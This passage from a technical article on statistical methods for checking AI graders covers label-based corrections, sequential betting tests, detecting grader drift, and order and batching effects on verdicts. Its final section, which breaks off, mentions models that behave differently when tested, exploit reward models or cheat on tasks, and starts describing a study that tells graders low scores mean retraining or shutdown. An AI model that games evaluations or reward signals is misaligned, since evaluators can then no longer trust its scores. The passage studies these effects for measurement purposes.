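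The correction allows the share of good answers to differ between the labelled set and the new answers, but it requires the grader's error rates to be the same on both. If the new bad answers contain subtler mistakes than the labelled ones did, the grader will miss more of them, and the corrected share of good answers will be too high.

### Adding the average gap

Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, also works for scores that are not simply pass or fail. It uses the identity

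mean human label = mean grader score + mean of (human label − grader score)

The tester calculates the mean grader score from all the answers, and the mean gap from a random sample that people have labelled.

The same grader passes 84% of the 10,000 answers. If people labeled a random sample of 200, they would typically pass 18 that the grader failed, fail 6 that it passed, and agree with it on the other 176. Their pass rate would be higher than the grader's by (18 − 6)/200, or 6 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is again 90%.

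The standard error is 2.4 points, slightly worse than the 2.1 points from the 200 human labels alone. This grader misgrades 12% of the answers, so the gap varies more than the labels do. If it misgraded only 2%, half in each direction, the standard error would be about 1.0 point. People would have to label about 830 answers to match that without a grader.

A tester can avoid losing precision by multiplying every grader score by a weight below 1. For the weaker grader, the best weight is about 0.4, which lowers the standard error to 1.9 points. However, Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, cite a proof that such corrections save at most half of the labels when the grader is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

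### Ranking systems without human labels

Without human labels, a developer can't be sure of identifying the best of several systems if the grader's bias can differ between them. A grader that overrates every system equally still ranks them correctly, but one that favors some systems may not. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that when bias can differ in this way, any procedure that uses only the grader's scores will, in some possible situation, pick a wrong system at least half the time, however many scores it collects.

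Grader scores alone cannot show which of two systems is better if the grader may be biased. Suppose the grader's average is 0.80 for system A and 0.75 for system B. The grader may be accurate, in which case A is better, or it may overrate A by 0.10, for example because A writes longer answers, in which case B is better. The scores are the same in both cases, so a procedure that uses only the scores picks A with the same probability x in both. Its probability of error is 1 − x if A is better and x if B is better, and at least one of these must be a half or more. Collecting more scores makes the two averages more precise but does not help distinguish the cases.

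The theorem places no limit on the bias. If a tester had good reason to think the grader's bias differed by less than 0.05 between A and B, the ranking would still hold, but that reason could not come from the scores.

Comparisons between pairs of answers have the same problem. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes quality and a grader's preferences in presentation as perfectly confounded in such data. It proposes using a few trusted labels to check whether a correction is justified for each grader, feature and task, or collecting paired renderings, which separate the two effects by design. Among fifteen graders, it found a strong preference for wordy answers in cheap models but none in frontier models, so a correction that suits one grader may be wrong for another.

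### Choosing which answers people label

Developers often send the answers that look doubtful to people for labeling. Ao and colleagues prove that the plain average of labels collected this way can stay wrong even with unlimited labels.

Suppose people check all 1,600 answers that the grader failed and a random 10% (840) of the 8,400 that it passed. They find that 900 of the failed answers and 810 of the sampled passed answers are good. The share of good answers among those checked is 1,710/2,440, or 70%, although the true share of all 10,000 answers is 90%.

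Inverse probability weighting fixes this by dividing each gap by π, the probability that people would check that answer:

corrected mean = mean grader score + (1/N) × sum of (human label − grader score)/π

N is the total number of answers, and the sum covers those that people checked. The 900 good answers that the grader failed add 900/1, and the 30 bad ones that it passed subtract 30/0.1 = 300. The correction is 600/10,000, or 6 points, which again gives 90%.

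Every answer must have some chance of being checked by a person, and the tester must record that chance before seeing the label. If people never check answers of a certain kind, the gap for that kind remains unknown. Under these conditions, Ao and colleagues construct confidence sequences that stay valid when the tester uses the results so far to decide what to label next and when to stop. Very small chances make these sequences wider, because a label collected with a 10% chance counts ten times.

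Zhou and colleagues ask which labels lead to a decision fastest. They consider a developer who has updated a model and wants to know whether its accuracy rose by more than a set tolerance, fell by more than that, or did neither. The outcome Y for a question is +1 if only the new version answers it correctly, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise. People label one question at a time, and betting tests determine when the evidence is sufficient. Each label gives an estimate of the change in accuracy,

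Z = μ + (Y − m)/r

where m is the grader's prediction for that question, μ is its average prediction over all questions, and r is the chance of labelling that question relative to uniform random sampling.

Neyman allocation, the usual recommendation, makes r proportional to the grader's uncertainty. This minimizes the estimate's variance for a fixed number of labels, but it can severely weaken a betting test. Suppose the grader is 99% sure that only the new version is right about some question, so m is about 0.985, and r is 0.1 for that question. If the human label were −1, Z would be nearly 20 below μ. The gambler must be able to cover that loss, so her stakes have to be very small on every question, even if such a label never appears.

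Zhou and colleagues derive a design that labels each question at least in proportion to how far its outcome could fall below the prediction. In their simulations with well-calibrated graders, Neyman allocation needed on average 6.5 times as many labels as this design. In the hardest setting, the number of labels Neyman allocation needed rose from 1,426 to 2,743 as the grader's accuracy improved from 93.3% to 99.9%. On real language model updates, with Claude Opus 5.5 grading multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Neyman allocation needed 9.5 times as many labels as the new design.

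Uniform random sampling with the same correction did much better. It needed 1.16 times as many labels as the new design in the simulations and 1.36 times as many on MMLU-Pro. A developer who doesn't want to compute a special design therefore loses little by labelling questions at random. The new design is proven to be the fastest only as the permitted error rate approaches zero, and only when speed is measured in draws, which can include the same question more than once.

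### A worse system or a changed grader

All these corrections assume that the grader still behaves as it did when people labelled the answers. Suppose that its pass rate later falls from 84% to 79%. If the grader hasn't changed, the first formula gives the share of good answers as 82%, down from 90%. But the pass rate would also fall to 79%, with no change in the system, if the provider had replaced the grader with a version that passes 84% of good answers instead of 90%. A developer who mistakes one cause for the other may roll back a healthy system or leave a real fault in place.

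*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a sequential test, with an adjustable tolerance, that compares a model's outputs with those of a baseline version. In case studies on toxicity and translation quality, a few hundred examples were enough to detect meaningful changes. The test covers only changes in the model. It relies on a fixed way of scoring the behaviour, so a change in the scorer could be mistaken for a change in the model.

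Li keeps the answers fixed and re-scores them. The method works as follows:

1. Before monitoring starts, the developer sets aside some anchor items, 200 in the main experiments, with fixed human labels. The grader scores all of them once, which gives a baseline for the gap between its scores and the labels.
2. A cheap grader then scores every live answer, and an expensive grader scores a random 30%. Prediction-powered inference combines the two, with the expensive grader in the place of people. A separate betting test for each criterion and topic checks whether the average has fallen more than 0.05 below its normal level.
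3. After every fifth live answer, the expensive grader also re-scores one randomly chosen anchor item.
4. A second family of betting tests checks whether the gap on the anchors still matches the baseline.

All scores run from 0 to 1, and the gap statistic for an anchor item is

g = (grader's score − human label + 1) / 2

which also lies between 0 and 1. If b is the baseline average of g, one gambler bets that the grader has become harsher, and her wealth changes by a factor of 1 + λ(b − g). Another bets on leniency with a factor of 1 + λ(g − b). As before, λ sets the stake. For instance, if an anchor has a human label of 0.75 and the grader now gives it 0.50, g is 0.375. With b = 0.5 and λ = 1, the first gambler gains 12.5% and the second loses 12.5%.

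Five criteria with two directions each give ten gamblers, and Li lets the anchor tests raise a false alarm at most 10% of the time. The Bonferroni correction therefore sets each gambler's threshold at 10/0.1 = 100 units. Ville's inequality guarantees the 10% limit no matter when Li stops testing.

The live answers never enter the anchor tests, so a decline in the system cannot cause an anchor alarm. A change in the grader can set off both kinds of alarm, which is why the method needs a rule for combining them. The rule uses a guard window of W live answers:

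- If neither kind of test raises an alarm, the verdict is no drift.
- If the anchor alarm comes before the live alarm or at most W answers after it, or comes alone, the verdict is grader drift.
- If the live alarm comes and no anchor alarm follows within W answers, the verdict is system drift.

With a window W of 300 answers and a live alarm at answer 600, the developer waits until answer 900 before blaming the system. When the grader has changed, a developer using this rule wrongly blames the system exactly when the live alarm comes more than W answers before the anchor alarm. Frequent anchor scoring and a wide window make this error less likely, while heavier sampling of live answers makes it more likely because the live tests then react sooner to the changed scores. A wider window means a longer wait before blaming the system, but it never raises the probability of wrongly blaming the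 grader above 10%.

By design, the verdict is grader drift when both the system and the grader change, because the live alarm can't be trusted once the grader has changed. A real decline in the system can then stay hidden until the developer sets a new baseline.

### How well the anchors worked

Li used two datasets with human ratings, 1,498 chatbot answers from HelpSteer2 and 1,498 summaries from TL;DR. For each condition, Li simulated 60 streams of 1,200 items drawn from these datasets, with any change starting at item 300. The expensive grader was Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one condition, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced it, which raised the average score on most criteria by 0.02 to 0.07. In another, Gemini 3.1 Pro received a stricter prompt, which lowered most averages by 0.04 to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and all of them by 0.10 to 0.23 on TL;DR.

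Li compared the betting tests with two older methods on the same anchor scores. One was a rolling z-test, which compares the latest gaps with the baseline at the 5% level after every new observation. The other was Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, with a threshold that Li had calibrated on 60 extra streams without drift. Each cell gives the result for HelpSteer2 and then for TL;DR:

| Method | False alarms without drift | Detects Gemini 3.5 Flash | Detects stricter prompt |
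|---|---|---|---|
| Betting | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% |
| Rolling z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% |

The z-test raises false alarms because it is applied repeatedly at a fixed 5% level. Page–Hinkley rarely raised false alarms but mostly missed the subtler change. For the stricter prompt on TL;DR, Page–Hinkley found every change in a median of 248 items, compared with 205 for betting, so betting is only slightly faster when the change is large. Li did not test other sequential methods on the anchors, such as a z-test with a threshold corrected for repeated looks.

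For the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash on HelpSteer2, Li also reports detection in 60 of 60 streams, which seems to contradict the 97%. Li doesn't explain the difference, but the 60 final verdicts probably include two alarms that came before the change. Excluding them would leave 58 true detections, or 97%. Subtracting early alarms also reproduces the z-test's figures. The test raised 16 early alarms on HelpSteer2 and 10 on TL;DR, which leaves 44 of 60 (73%) and 50 of 60 (83%). The better estimate of how often the method detects this change is 97%.

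The method never attributed the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash to the system, but this was an easy case because the new grader was more lenient and the live tests react only to falling scores. The stricter prompt is a harder test because it lowers the live scores. In half of the 120 streams with this change, the system also got worse. The rule wrongly attributed the change to the system alone in 29 of the 120 HelpSteer2 streams with a window of 50 items, and in 10 with a window of 300. On TL;DR, the same increase in window size reduced the errors from 5 to none. Li's summary reports this last result as 240 correct verdicts out of 240, but the detailed results cover 120 streams.

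Attribution became unreliable when anchor scores were too sparse. In a further condition, Li lowered the expensive grader's scores by 0.25 and kept the window at 50 items. With 200 anchors and a re-scoring after every fifth item, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the system in none of the 120 HelpSteer2 streams and 6 of the 120 TL;DR streams. With 50 anchors and a re-scoring after every twentieth item, those counts rose to 98 and 112. The live tests detected the changed grader long before the anchor tests had enough data, so a developer with sparse anchors would have received a confident but wrong diagnosis.

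When only the system got worse, the method attributed the decline to the system in 41 of 60 HelpSteer2 streams and 56 of 60 TL;DR streams. It wrongly attributed the decline to the grader in two streams of each set and missed it in the rest. The simulated decline affected one criterion in one topic, such as helpfulness in creative writing. A test that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline of this kind, even when the expensive grader scored 30% of the answers.

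The arrangement costs about 64% as much as having the expensive grader score every live answer. Sampling 30% of the live answers accounts for 30 percentage points, the anchors for 20 and the cheap grader for 12.5. A version that costs 21% as much missed most declines in the system. These figures exclude the cost of human labels for the anchors.

### What the anchor method assumes

All the graders in these experiments were Gemini models. Gemini 3.5 Flash is a smaller kind of model than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the switch may not resemble an ordinary update. Li collected each grader's scores once and drew every stream from them, so the 60 streams in a condition reuse the same scores and don't measure how a grader's scores vary from call to call.

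Stored scores also make the baseline exact. A live grader may score the same anchor differently on another day, so a baseline from a single pass over 200 anchors will be slightly off. A test that can detect any constant difference will eventually detect this error, even if the grader never changes. Allowing a tolerance around the baseline, or averaging repeated scorings, would reduce the problem.

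The change always came at item 300, after about 60 anchor scorings. The test never resets the gamblers' money, so a change after a year of stable scores would probably take longer to detect. The anchor tests also pool all topics. If an update affected only how the grader scores code, most anchors would show no change.

Li assumes that the human labels remain a valid standard, and recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time. The tests compare the present gap with the original gap on the same items, so the fixed human label cancels out of the average, leaving the grader's new score minus its old one. If people's standards change and the grader doesn't, the anchor tests won't raise an alarm, although the grader no longer agrees with people. An alarm may also follow an update that brought the grader closer to the new standard. The method also requires the grader to treat anchors like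 live answers, which it might not do if it could tell them apart.

### Severity and version changes in essay grading

A larger study covers more graders and real version changes but has no sequential test. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 graders from four providers score 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school exam, three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data, although the only evidence for the date is the author's own records.

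The most lenient grader, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 30 points above the human reference on average, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 189 points below it. Yet the correlations with the human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 graders. Adding or subtracting a constant doesn't change a correlation, so a developer who chose a grader by correlation would not notice the 219-point gap. The human scores came from essay-correction websites that give no information about the raters, so it is uncertain what an unbiased score would be, but this doesn't affect the gap between two graders.

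On a second set of 1,400 English essays, the highest and lowest average scores among the 11 graders differed by 15 to 33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%. The range across 11 graders tends to be wider than the gap between two people, but measured by standard deviation, the graders still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people. The graders' order from lenient to harsh changed considerably when Sunkavalli reworded the English instructions, so a correction for severity may not work with a new prompt.

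All five changes of version or generation shifted the average score on the Portuguese essays:

| Old grader | New grader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

To test these shifts, Sunkavalli randomly reversed the signs of the essay-by-essay differences many times and recorded the largest average shift each time. All five real shifts were larger than 99% of the recorded ones. Agreement with people clearly changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that updates would change severity but not agreement.

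After seeing these results, Sunkavalli tried a simple monitor in which the old and new versions score the same 20 essays three times each and a paired t-test compares the averages. Its false-alarm rate was 4 to 6%, and its power was at least 86% for four of the five changes. Detecting the 19-point shift between the two Opus versions took about 100 essays. A monitor based on changes in agreement with people was less efficient, with 77% power for the largest shift at 20 essays.

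This monitor needs no human labels because it compares each essay's new score with its old one, which probably also explains much of its efficiency. Li's betting tests needed about 100 anchor scorings to detect the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash on HelpSteer2, partly because they compare randomly chosen anchors with an overall average, so differences between anchors add noise. The t-test, however, has a fixed sample size. If a developer ran it every week for a year and the 52 tests were independent, there would be a 93% chance of at least one false alarm.

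Human labels are still needed to correct the scores after a grader changes. Switching the grader from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would make a group of students appear to decline by 133 points. When Sunkavalli adjusted each version to match human scores on 100 essays, the apparent decline averaged 0.1 points, although a single adjustment could be off by about 13 points in either direction.

Adjusting the average is much less effective at correcting the scores of individual essays. With Nova Lite as the grader and a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays failed despite human scores high enough to pass. After an adjustment based on 100 human-scored essays, 10% wrongly failed and 16% wrongly passed.

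## When one verdict influences the next

Most of the calculations so far assume that verdicts on different items are independent. This assumption often fails when people decide one case after another, and when AI graders can see other items or earlier scores.

### Judges, loan officers and umpires

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, found that asylum judges in the United States, loan officers in India and baseball umpires were all less likely to say yes after a previous yes. Strong and weak cases might happen to alternate, which could produce the same pattern, so in each setting the researchers needed a way to hold the quality of the cases constant.

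The asylum data cover 150,357 decisions by 357 judges. Courts assign cases to their judges at random, and the judges take them in order of arrival. A wave of strong applications would reach every judge in a court, so the researchers adjusted for the recent grant rates of a judge's colleagues, as well as for the judge's own grant rate and the applicant's nationality. Overall, judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after a grant than after a denial. But some judges grant or deny almost every application from certain countries, so their previous decision can have little effect on those cases. When the researchers excluded those decisions and included only cases of the same legal type on the same day, the difference was 3.3 points. Judges were 5.5 points less likely to grant asylum after two grants in a row than after two denials.

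If a yes lowers the chance of another yes by d, and a is the overall share of yeses, then

share of decisions reversed = 2 × d × a × (1 − a)

When d is 3.3 points and a is close to one half, this is about 1.6%, the figure Chen and colleagues give for these asylum cases. They cannot tell which decisions were wrong, because nobody knows the right answer in each case.

The loan data do have right answers, because they come from a field experiment that used old applications with known repayment outcomes. In it, 188 loan officers reviewed six applications per session in random order. Some officers earned 20 rupees for every approval, whether the loan was good or bad. These officers were 8 percentage points less likely to approve an application after approving the previous one than after rejecting it. The difference was 23 points among those who approved between 30 and 70% of applications in their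 other sessions. When pay depended on accuracy, the effect disappeared in the full group and fell to about 5 points in that subgroup.

One flaw in the experiment was that most sessions contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, so a good loan made the next one slightly more likely to be bad. The officers didn't know this, and they were poor at telling good loans from bad ones. Under the flat payment they approved 86% of good loans and 72% of bad ones, so the fixed mix of loans could account for a difference of only about 0.6 percentage points.

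Umpires provide the most data. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire must call the pitch a strike if it crossed a defined zone over home plate, and a ball if it didn't. A tracking system recorded the location of about 1.5 million such pitches, which let the researchers compare calls on pitches in the same place. When an umpire called two pitches in a row, calling the first a strike made the umpire 1.5 percentage points less likely to call the second a strike. The effect was 3.5 points for pitches within 1.5 inches of the edge of the zone and 0.2 points for obvious pitches.

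Chen and colleagues favour an explanation based on the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a streak is due to end. If they are right, the effect should be stronger after longer streaks and in unclear cases, and it mostly was. If people were instead following a quota, only the number of yeses they had recently given would matter, not the order. But order did matter for the umpires. Compared with two balls in a row, a ball followed by a strike made the next strike 1.9 points less likely, while a strike followed by a ball made it only 0.7 points less likely. The judges showed a similar difference, but the loan officers did not. Umpires also reversed themselves more after correct calls (1.8 points) than after incorrect ones (0.7), the opposite of what we would expect if they were compensating teams for bad calls.

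The researchers could not rule out a contrast effect, in which an average case looks weak after a strong one. Decision records don't show whether a judge expected a weak case or saw the case as weak by comparison. Either way, human labels can also depend on the order in which people see the items, so testers who use those labels as a reference should shuffle the items for the labellers too.

### Items that share a prompt

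Xie and Alanwar measured how much an AI grader's verdict depends on the other items in its prompt. They used 2,000 items for each of three tasks: rating the harm in social media comments, grading short science answers, and predicting star ratings from reviews. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged every item alone and in batches of 25, with the items randomly divided into batches three times. For each batch, the model wrote all 25 verdicts in one reply. The researchers then turned each verdict into a yes or no, such as whether a science answer was fully correct.

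Moving an item to a new random batch changed 11 to 22% of the decisions on harm and science answers. Any trivial change to the prompt could have caused some of these changes, so the researchers also tested renaming the items' labels and rewording the instructions while keeping the batch the same. The more disruptive of these two changes altered 4.2 to 8.4% of decisions, and a new batch altered 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than that. For four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, a new batch changed 6 to 15% of decisions.

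Star ratings were much more stable, with 2.9 to 3.9% of decisions changing. The reviews usually made the customer's opinion obvious. Before the experiment, Xie and Alanwar had decided to call the effect general only if it exceeded the effect of the trivial changes by at least 2 points. Science grading met that minimum for all five models, but star ratings didn't meet it for any, so Xie and Alanwar claim the effect only for tasks with real ambiguity.

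An accuracy check would barely have revealed the problem. One common measure is the probability that a grader ranks a randomly chosen positive item above a randomly chosen negative one. For harm and science answers, batching changed this probability by between −0.033 and +0.010, because the changed verdicts included both new errors and new corrections. The share of positive verdicts sometimes changed much more. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of comments as harmful when it saw them alone and 31% in batches. A developer who switched to batches to save money could mistake this 18-point fall for drift.

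### Order, position and company

A new batch changes which other items share the prompt, the order in which they appear, and the item's own position. To separate these factors, Xie and Alanwar changed some and kept the rest fixed. When they shuffled the same 25 comments, Qwen3-8B changed 12.8% of its decisions on harm. When they also changed which comments shared the prompt, it changed 14.9%, only 2.1 percentage points more.

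The researchers also estimated how much each factor affects the underlying score that the grader compares with its threshold. The order of the neighbours accounted for 42 to 69% of the variance in this score between batches, and the item's own position for 9 to 32%. Membership, meaning which items were in the batch, accounted for 11 to 22% in the most precise runs. A measure they had chosen before the experiment gave a higher estimate for membership, 22 to 44%, but it gave too much weight to the first position in the batch.

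Small movements in the score can change many decisions. In Xie and Alanwar's model, scores follow a normal curve and the threshold lies in the middle. If a change of batch contributes 1% of the variance in scores, about 4.5% of decisions change, and if it contributes 10%, about 14.4% change. The share of changed decisions grows roughly with the square root of the batch's contribution, so cutting that contribution tenfold removes only about two thirds of the changes.

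This also limits what a majority vote can do. Xie and Alanwar had the five smaller models judge each batch in nine different orders and took the majority verdict for every item. This required nine times as many judgments, yet 52 to 60% of the differences between one division into batches and another remained. Part of what remained comes from which items share a batch, and reordering can't change that. But their model predicts that 42 to 45% of the differences would remain even if batch membership had no influence, because a majority vote ignores how close each score was to the threshold.

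Voting over different batches also averages out the effect of which items are graded together, but it doesn't restore the verdict the grader gives to an item alone. Verdicts from one random batch disagreed with the single-item verdicts on 16.0% of decisions on average, and the majority over fifteen batches still disagreed on 12.6%. The grader apparently tends to judge some items differently in a batch than alone. The single-item verdict isn't always better. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, the majority matched the human label in more than half of the disagreements.

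The researchers tested whether the model's earlier verdicts influence its next one, or whether only the other texts do, by stopping the model just before it wrote a verdict and editing what came before. Replacing its earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7 to 23% of decisions, and replacing the neighbouring texts changed 9 to 26%. When the researchers shuffled most of the other items, 4.0% of decisions changed in the first position, where there are no earlier verdicts, compared with 9.9 to 11.8% in the other positions they tracked.

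These percentages show serial dependence but not its direction, because a changed verdict could mean that the grader followed its earlier verdicts or moved away from them. Batching could therefore make streaks longer or shorter than they would be if verdicts were independent, and a tester has to measure which. The results also come from open models of modest size. Xie and Alanwar report a similar effect in a closed moderation model, but they have not released those data. With batches of 16, the model changed 9 to 11% of its decisions, compared with under 2% when they ran identical batches twice.

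### Earlier scores left in the prompt

A grader can also see an old score when it judges a revised answer. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested eight graders on 20 fixed texts, which included summaries, code reviews, stories and factual answers. The graders scored every text from 0 to 5 with three versions of the prompt:

- The first contained only the task, the answer and the scoring instructions.
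- The second added that the answer was a revision.
- The third also gave an attempt number and a previous score, which the researchers had drawn at random between 0 and 3.99.

A score of 4 counted as acceptance, so every invented score was a rejection. The text never changed, so an independent grader should have given the same average score each time.

Seven of the eight graders gave lower scores with the third prompt than with the first. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score fell by 0.71 points and its acceptance rate by 22 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the drops were 0.41 points and 14 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear change. The experiment had about 185,000 valid scores, but Kapetanovic and colleagues based their error margins on the 20 texts, so repeated calls did not make the results look more certain than they were. All eight graders are now older models.

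The third prompt added both an attempt number and a score, so the score may not explain the whole fall. In a closer look at selected models, raising a low invented score made little difference, so the graders may have reacted more to the earlier rejection than to the number. Neither warning the graders to disregard the old information nor asking them to reason step by step reduced the fall. In a classification task from industry, adding a wrong earlier label changed about 10% of correct verdicts to that label.

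If a system revises an answer until a grader accepts it, and each grading prompt includes the previous score, one rejection makes another more likely. The record will then contain longer streaks of rejections than the quality of the revisions warrants.

Some graders work through a class of students in one conversation. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, had Grok 4.1 Fast grade 50 reports by graduate students in three ways: separately, in one conversation in alphabetical order of file name, and in one conversation in reverse order. They repeated each condition three times and averaged the grades. The grades from both conversations differed significantly from those given separately (p < 0.001), but the two orders did not differ significantly in overall level (p = 0.15).

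The order still affected individual students. On a scale where 1 means the same relative standing for everyone, grades from the two orders agreed at 0.53, and grades from the alphabetical order agreed with those from separate grading at only 0.37. Single runs of separate grading, on a larger set of reports, agreed with each other at 0.67 or better. The study also concludes that separate grading is better at finding the reports that people had marked low, but the evidence is thin. Of those 12 reports, the lowest fifth of the grader's ranking contained 5 with separate grading, compared with 4 and 3 in the conversations.

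### How dependence distorts a fixed-length test

First-order autocorrelation, r, is the correlation between each verdict and the next. In the simplest kind of serial dependence, the correlation is r between neighbours, r² between verdicts two places apart, r³ between those three apart, and so on. For a long record, the variance of the average verdict is then larger than under independence by a factor of

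1 + 2 × (r + r² + r³ + …) = (1 + r) / (1 − r)

If the correlation r between consecutive verdicts is 0.2, the variance of their average is 1.2/0.8 = 1.5 times what it would be if they were independent. A z-test that assumes independence therefore uses a standard error that is too small by a factor of √1.5. The result counts as bias when z is beyond 1.96, which now happens when the average is only 1.96/√1.5 = 1.60 true standard errors from the null value. If the null value is correct, the probability of this is 11% instead of the nominal 5%. A longer record doesn't help, because the variance is still 1.5 times as large as the test assumes.

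With an r of −0.2, the factor is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. The test then needs a deviation of 2.40 true standard errors, so its false-alarm rate falls to 1.6%, but it also loses power. The effects found in humans are mostly too small to matter here. A correlation of −0.033, the size of the asylum effect, would lower the false-alarm rate only from 5% to 4.3%.

Batching can distort a test more than these figures show, because anything that affects the whole prompt affects every verdict in it. If every pair of verdicts in a batch of k has correlation c, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (k − 1) × c. In a batch of 25, a correlation of only 0.05 gives a factor of 2.2 and a false-alarm rate of about 19%.

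In the two-slot test, coin flips decide which answer goes first, so first-slot wins are independent for any grader that ignores the order. Autocorrelation in those wins is therefore itself a sign of some slot bias. The 11% matters to a tester who wants to know whether one slot wins more often overall. With pass rates, independence isn't guaranteed even for an unbiased grader, because the order of good and bad answers isn't set by coin flips.

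### Betting on a grader that avoids streaks

A betting test for slot preference has the null hypothesis that each slot has a 50% chance of winning the next comparison, whatever the earlier verdicts were. A grader that switches slots 60% of the time has no overall preference, because each slot wins half the comparisons in the long run. But a slot that has just won has only a 40% chance of winning again, so the correlation between consecutive verdicts, r, is −0.2. The grader therefore violates the null hypothesis at every step after the first.

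Whether the gambler notices depends on her bets. If she always stakes 40% of her wealth on the first slot, she has about a 1% chance of ever reaching the 20 units that trigger an alarm. If she instead stakes 20% each time on the verdict switching slots, she wins 60% of her bets and typically reaches 20 units after about 150 verdicts. Her alarm is correct, because the next verdict is not a fair coin flip given the past, but it would be wrong to report that the grader prefers one slot.

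A grader that repeats its last slot 60% of the time, with an r of 0.2, leads to the opposite mistake. The gambler who always bets on the first slot can get rich from one lucky cluster of first-slot wins. The table compares her with the z-test when neither slot wins more often overall:

| Autocorrelation | Repeats the last slot | z-test reports a preference | Gambler ever reaches 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|
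| 0.2 | 60% | 11% | 10 to 12.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 3.6 to 5% |
| −0.2 | 40% | 1.6% | 0.8 to 1.3% |

Ville's inequality still holds in the first row, but it limits false alarms only when every bet is fair. Bets on the first slot are not fair here because they succeed 60% of the time right after a first-slot win.

The same distinction matters for pass rates. Suppose a grader passes 80% of answers in the long run, but its chance of passing the next answer is 84% after a pass and 64% after a fail. A gambler who tests whether each chance is at most 80%, and bets only after passes, would reach 20 units after about 700 verdicts. The chance does sometimes exceed 80%, but a developer would be wrong to conclude that the grader passes more than 80% of answers overall. The tester should therefore report which bets made money and estimate the overall rate separately.

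### Remedies and their costs

The most thorough remedy is to put one item in each prompt and leave out old scores and earlier conversations. Its cost is mainly the repeated instructions. Many providers charge less for text that they have recently processed and stored, called a cached prefix. If the instructions have S tokens (the word fragments that providers bill for), each item has L, and cached text costs a fraction f of the normal price, a single-item prompt costs

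f × S + L

tokens per item at the normal price, ignoring output and the initial cost of storing the prefix. With 1,000 tokens of instructions, 100 per item and an f of 0.1, the costs are:

| Method | Cost per item, in normally priced tokens |
|---|---|
| One item per prompt, no cache | 1,100 |
| One item per prompt, cached instructions | 200 |
| Batch of 25, no cache | 140 |
| Batch of 25, cached instructions | 104 |

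Caching thus removes most of the extra cost, but only if the instructions come before the item and the prefix exceeds the provider's minimum length, which ranges from 512 to 4,096 tokens depending on the model. Developers who run their own models can reuse stored text at almost no cost, so single-item prompts can be cheaper than uncached batches. Smaller batches are a poor compromise, because even with five items per prompt, 9 to 16% of decisions on harm and science answers differed from single-item grading.

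Randomizing the order of items takes almost no effort. Earlier answers can still influence later verdicts, but that influence no longer favours one group of items. If a developer always lists system A's answers after system B's, the influence of earlier answers could look like a difference in quality. With a fresh random order, that influence affects both systems equally on average, so it only adds noise. In a paired experiment, the original and edited answers should also go into separate prompts, or the grader's first verdict may influence its second.

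When batching is unavoidable, the tester can treat each batch as a single observation. A record of 2,000 items in batches of 25 gives 80 batch averages, and a t-test on these allows for any dependence within a batch, as long as the batches don't influence each other. The test loses little power with 80 batches but a lot with a few. With four, t must exceed 3.18 for significance at the 5% level, instead of about 1.96.

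Batching weakens a betting test more, because the gambler may place only one bet per batch. If she stakes as much as she can on the first slot, each batch multiplies her wealth by twice the first slot's share of wins. Against a grader that picks the first slot 60% of the time with independent verdicts, that factor is usually near 1.2. She needs about 18 batches, or 450 verdicts, to reach 20 units, compared with 150 verdicts when she bets on every one. Betting on which slot wins the majority of each batch cuts this to about 12 batches, although the null hypothesis is then that each slot is equally likely to win the majority. Neither bet has an advantage against the grader that avoids streaks if it starts each prompt afresh with a fair first verdict, so the limit on false alarms holds again for a test of overall preference.

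## Experiments with graders and models that respond to evaluation

Separate prompts and shuffled items keep verdicts from influencing one another. They don't help if a grader or a graded model behaves differently because it is being tested, or because training rewards it for high scores. Even with independent verdicts, a bias test may then pass a grader that is lenient in use, pass a reward model whose errors matter only once a model learns to exploit them in training, or count tasks as solved when a model cheated.

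### Graders that read about the consequences

A grader's prompt sometimes explains what the scores are for. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether this information changes the verdicts. They had Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 label each response in a fixed set of 1,520 as safe or unsafe. Two benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, supplied harmful requests, and a third, MT-Bench, supplied ordinary questions. Each response was safe and helpful, subtly harmful, openly harmful, or a refusal.

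Each grader judged every response with four prompts. The neutral prompt said only that the grader was a helpful assistant. The other three added a note about the model that had written the response:

- low scores would lead to retraining
- low scores would lead to permanent shutdown
- high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users

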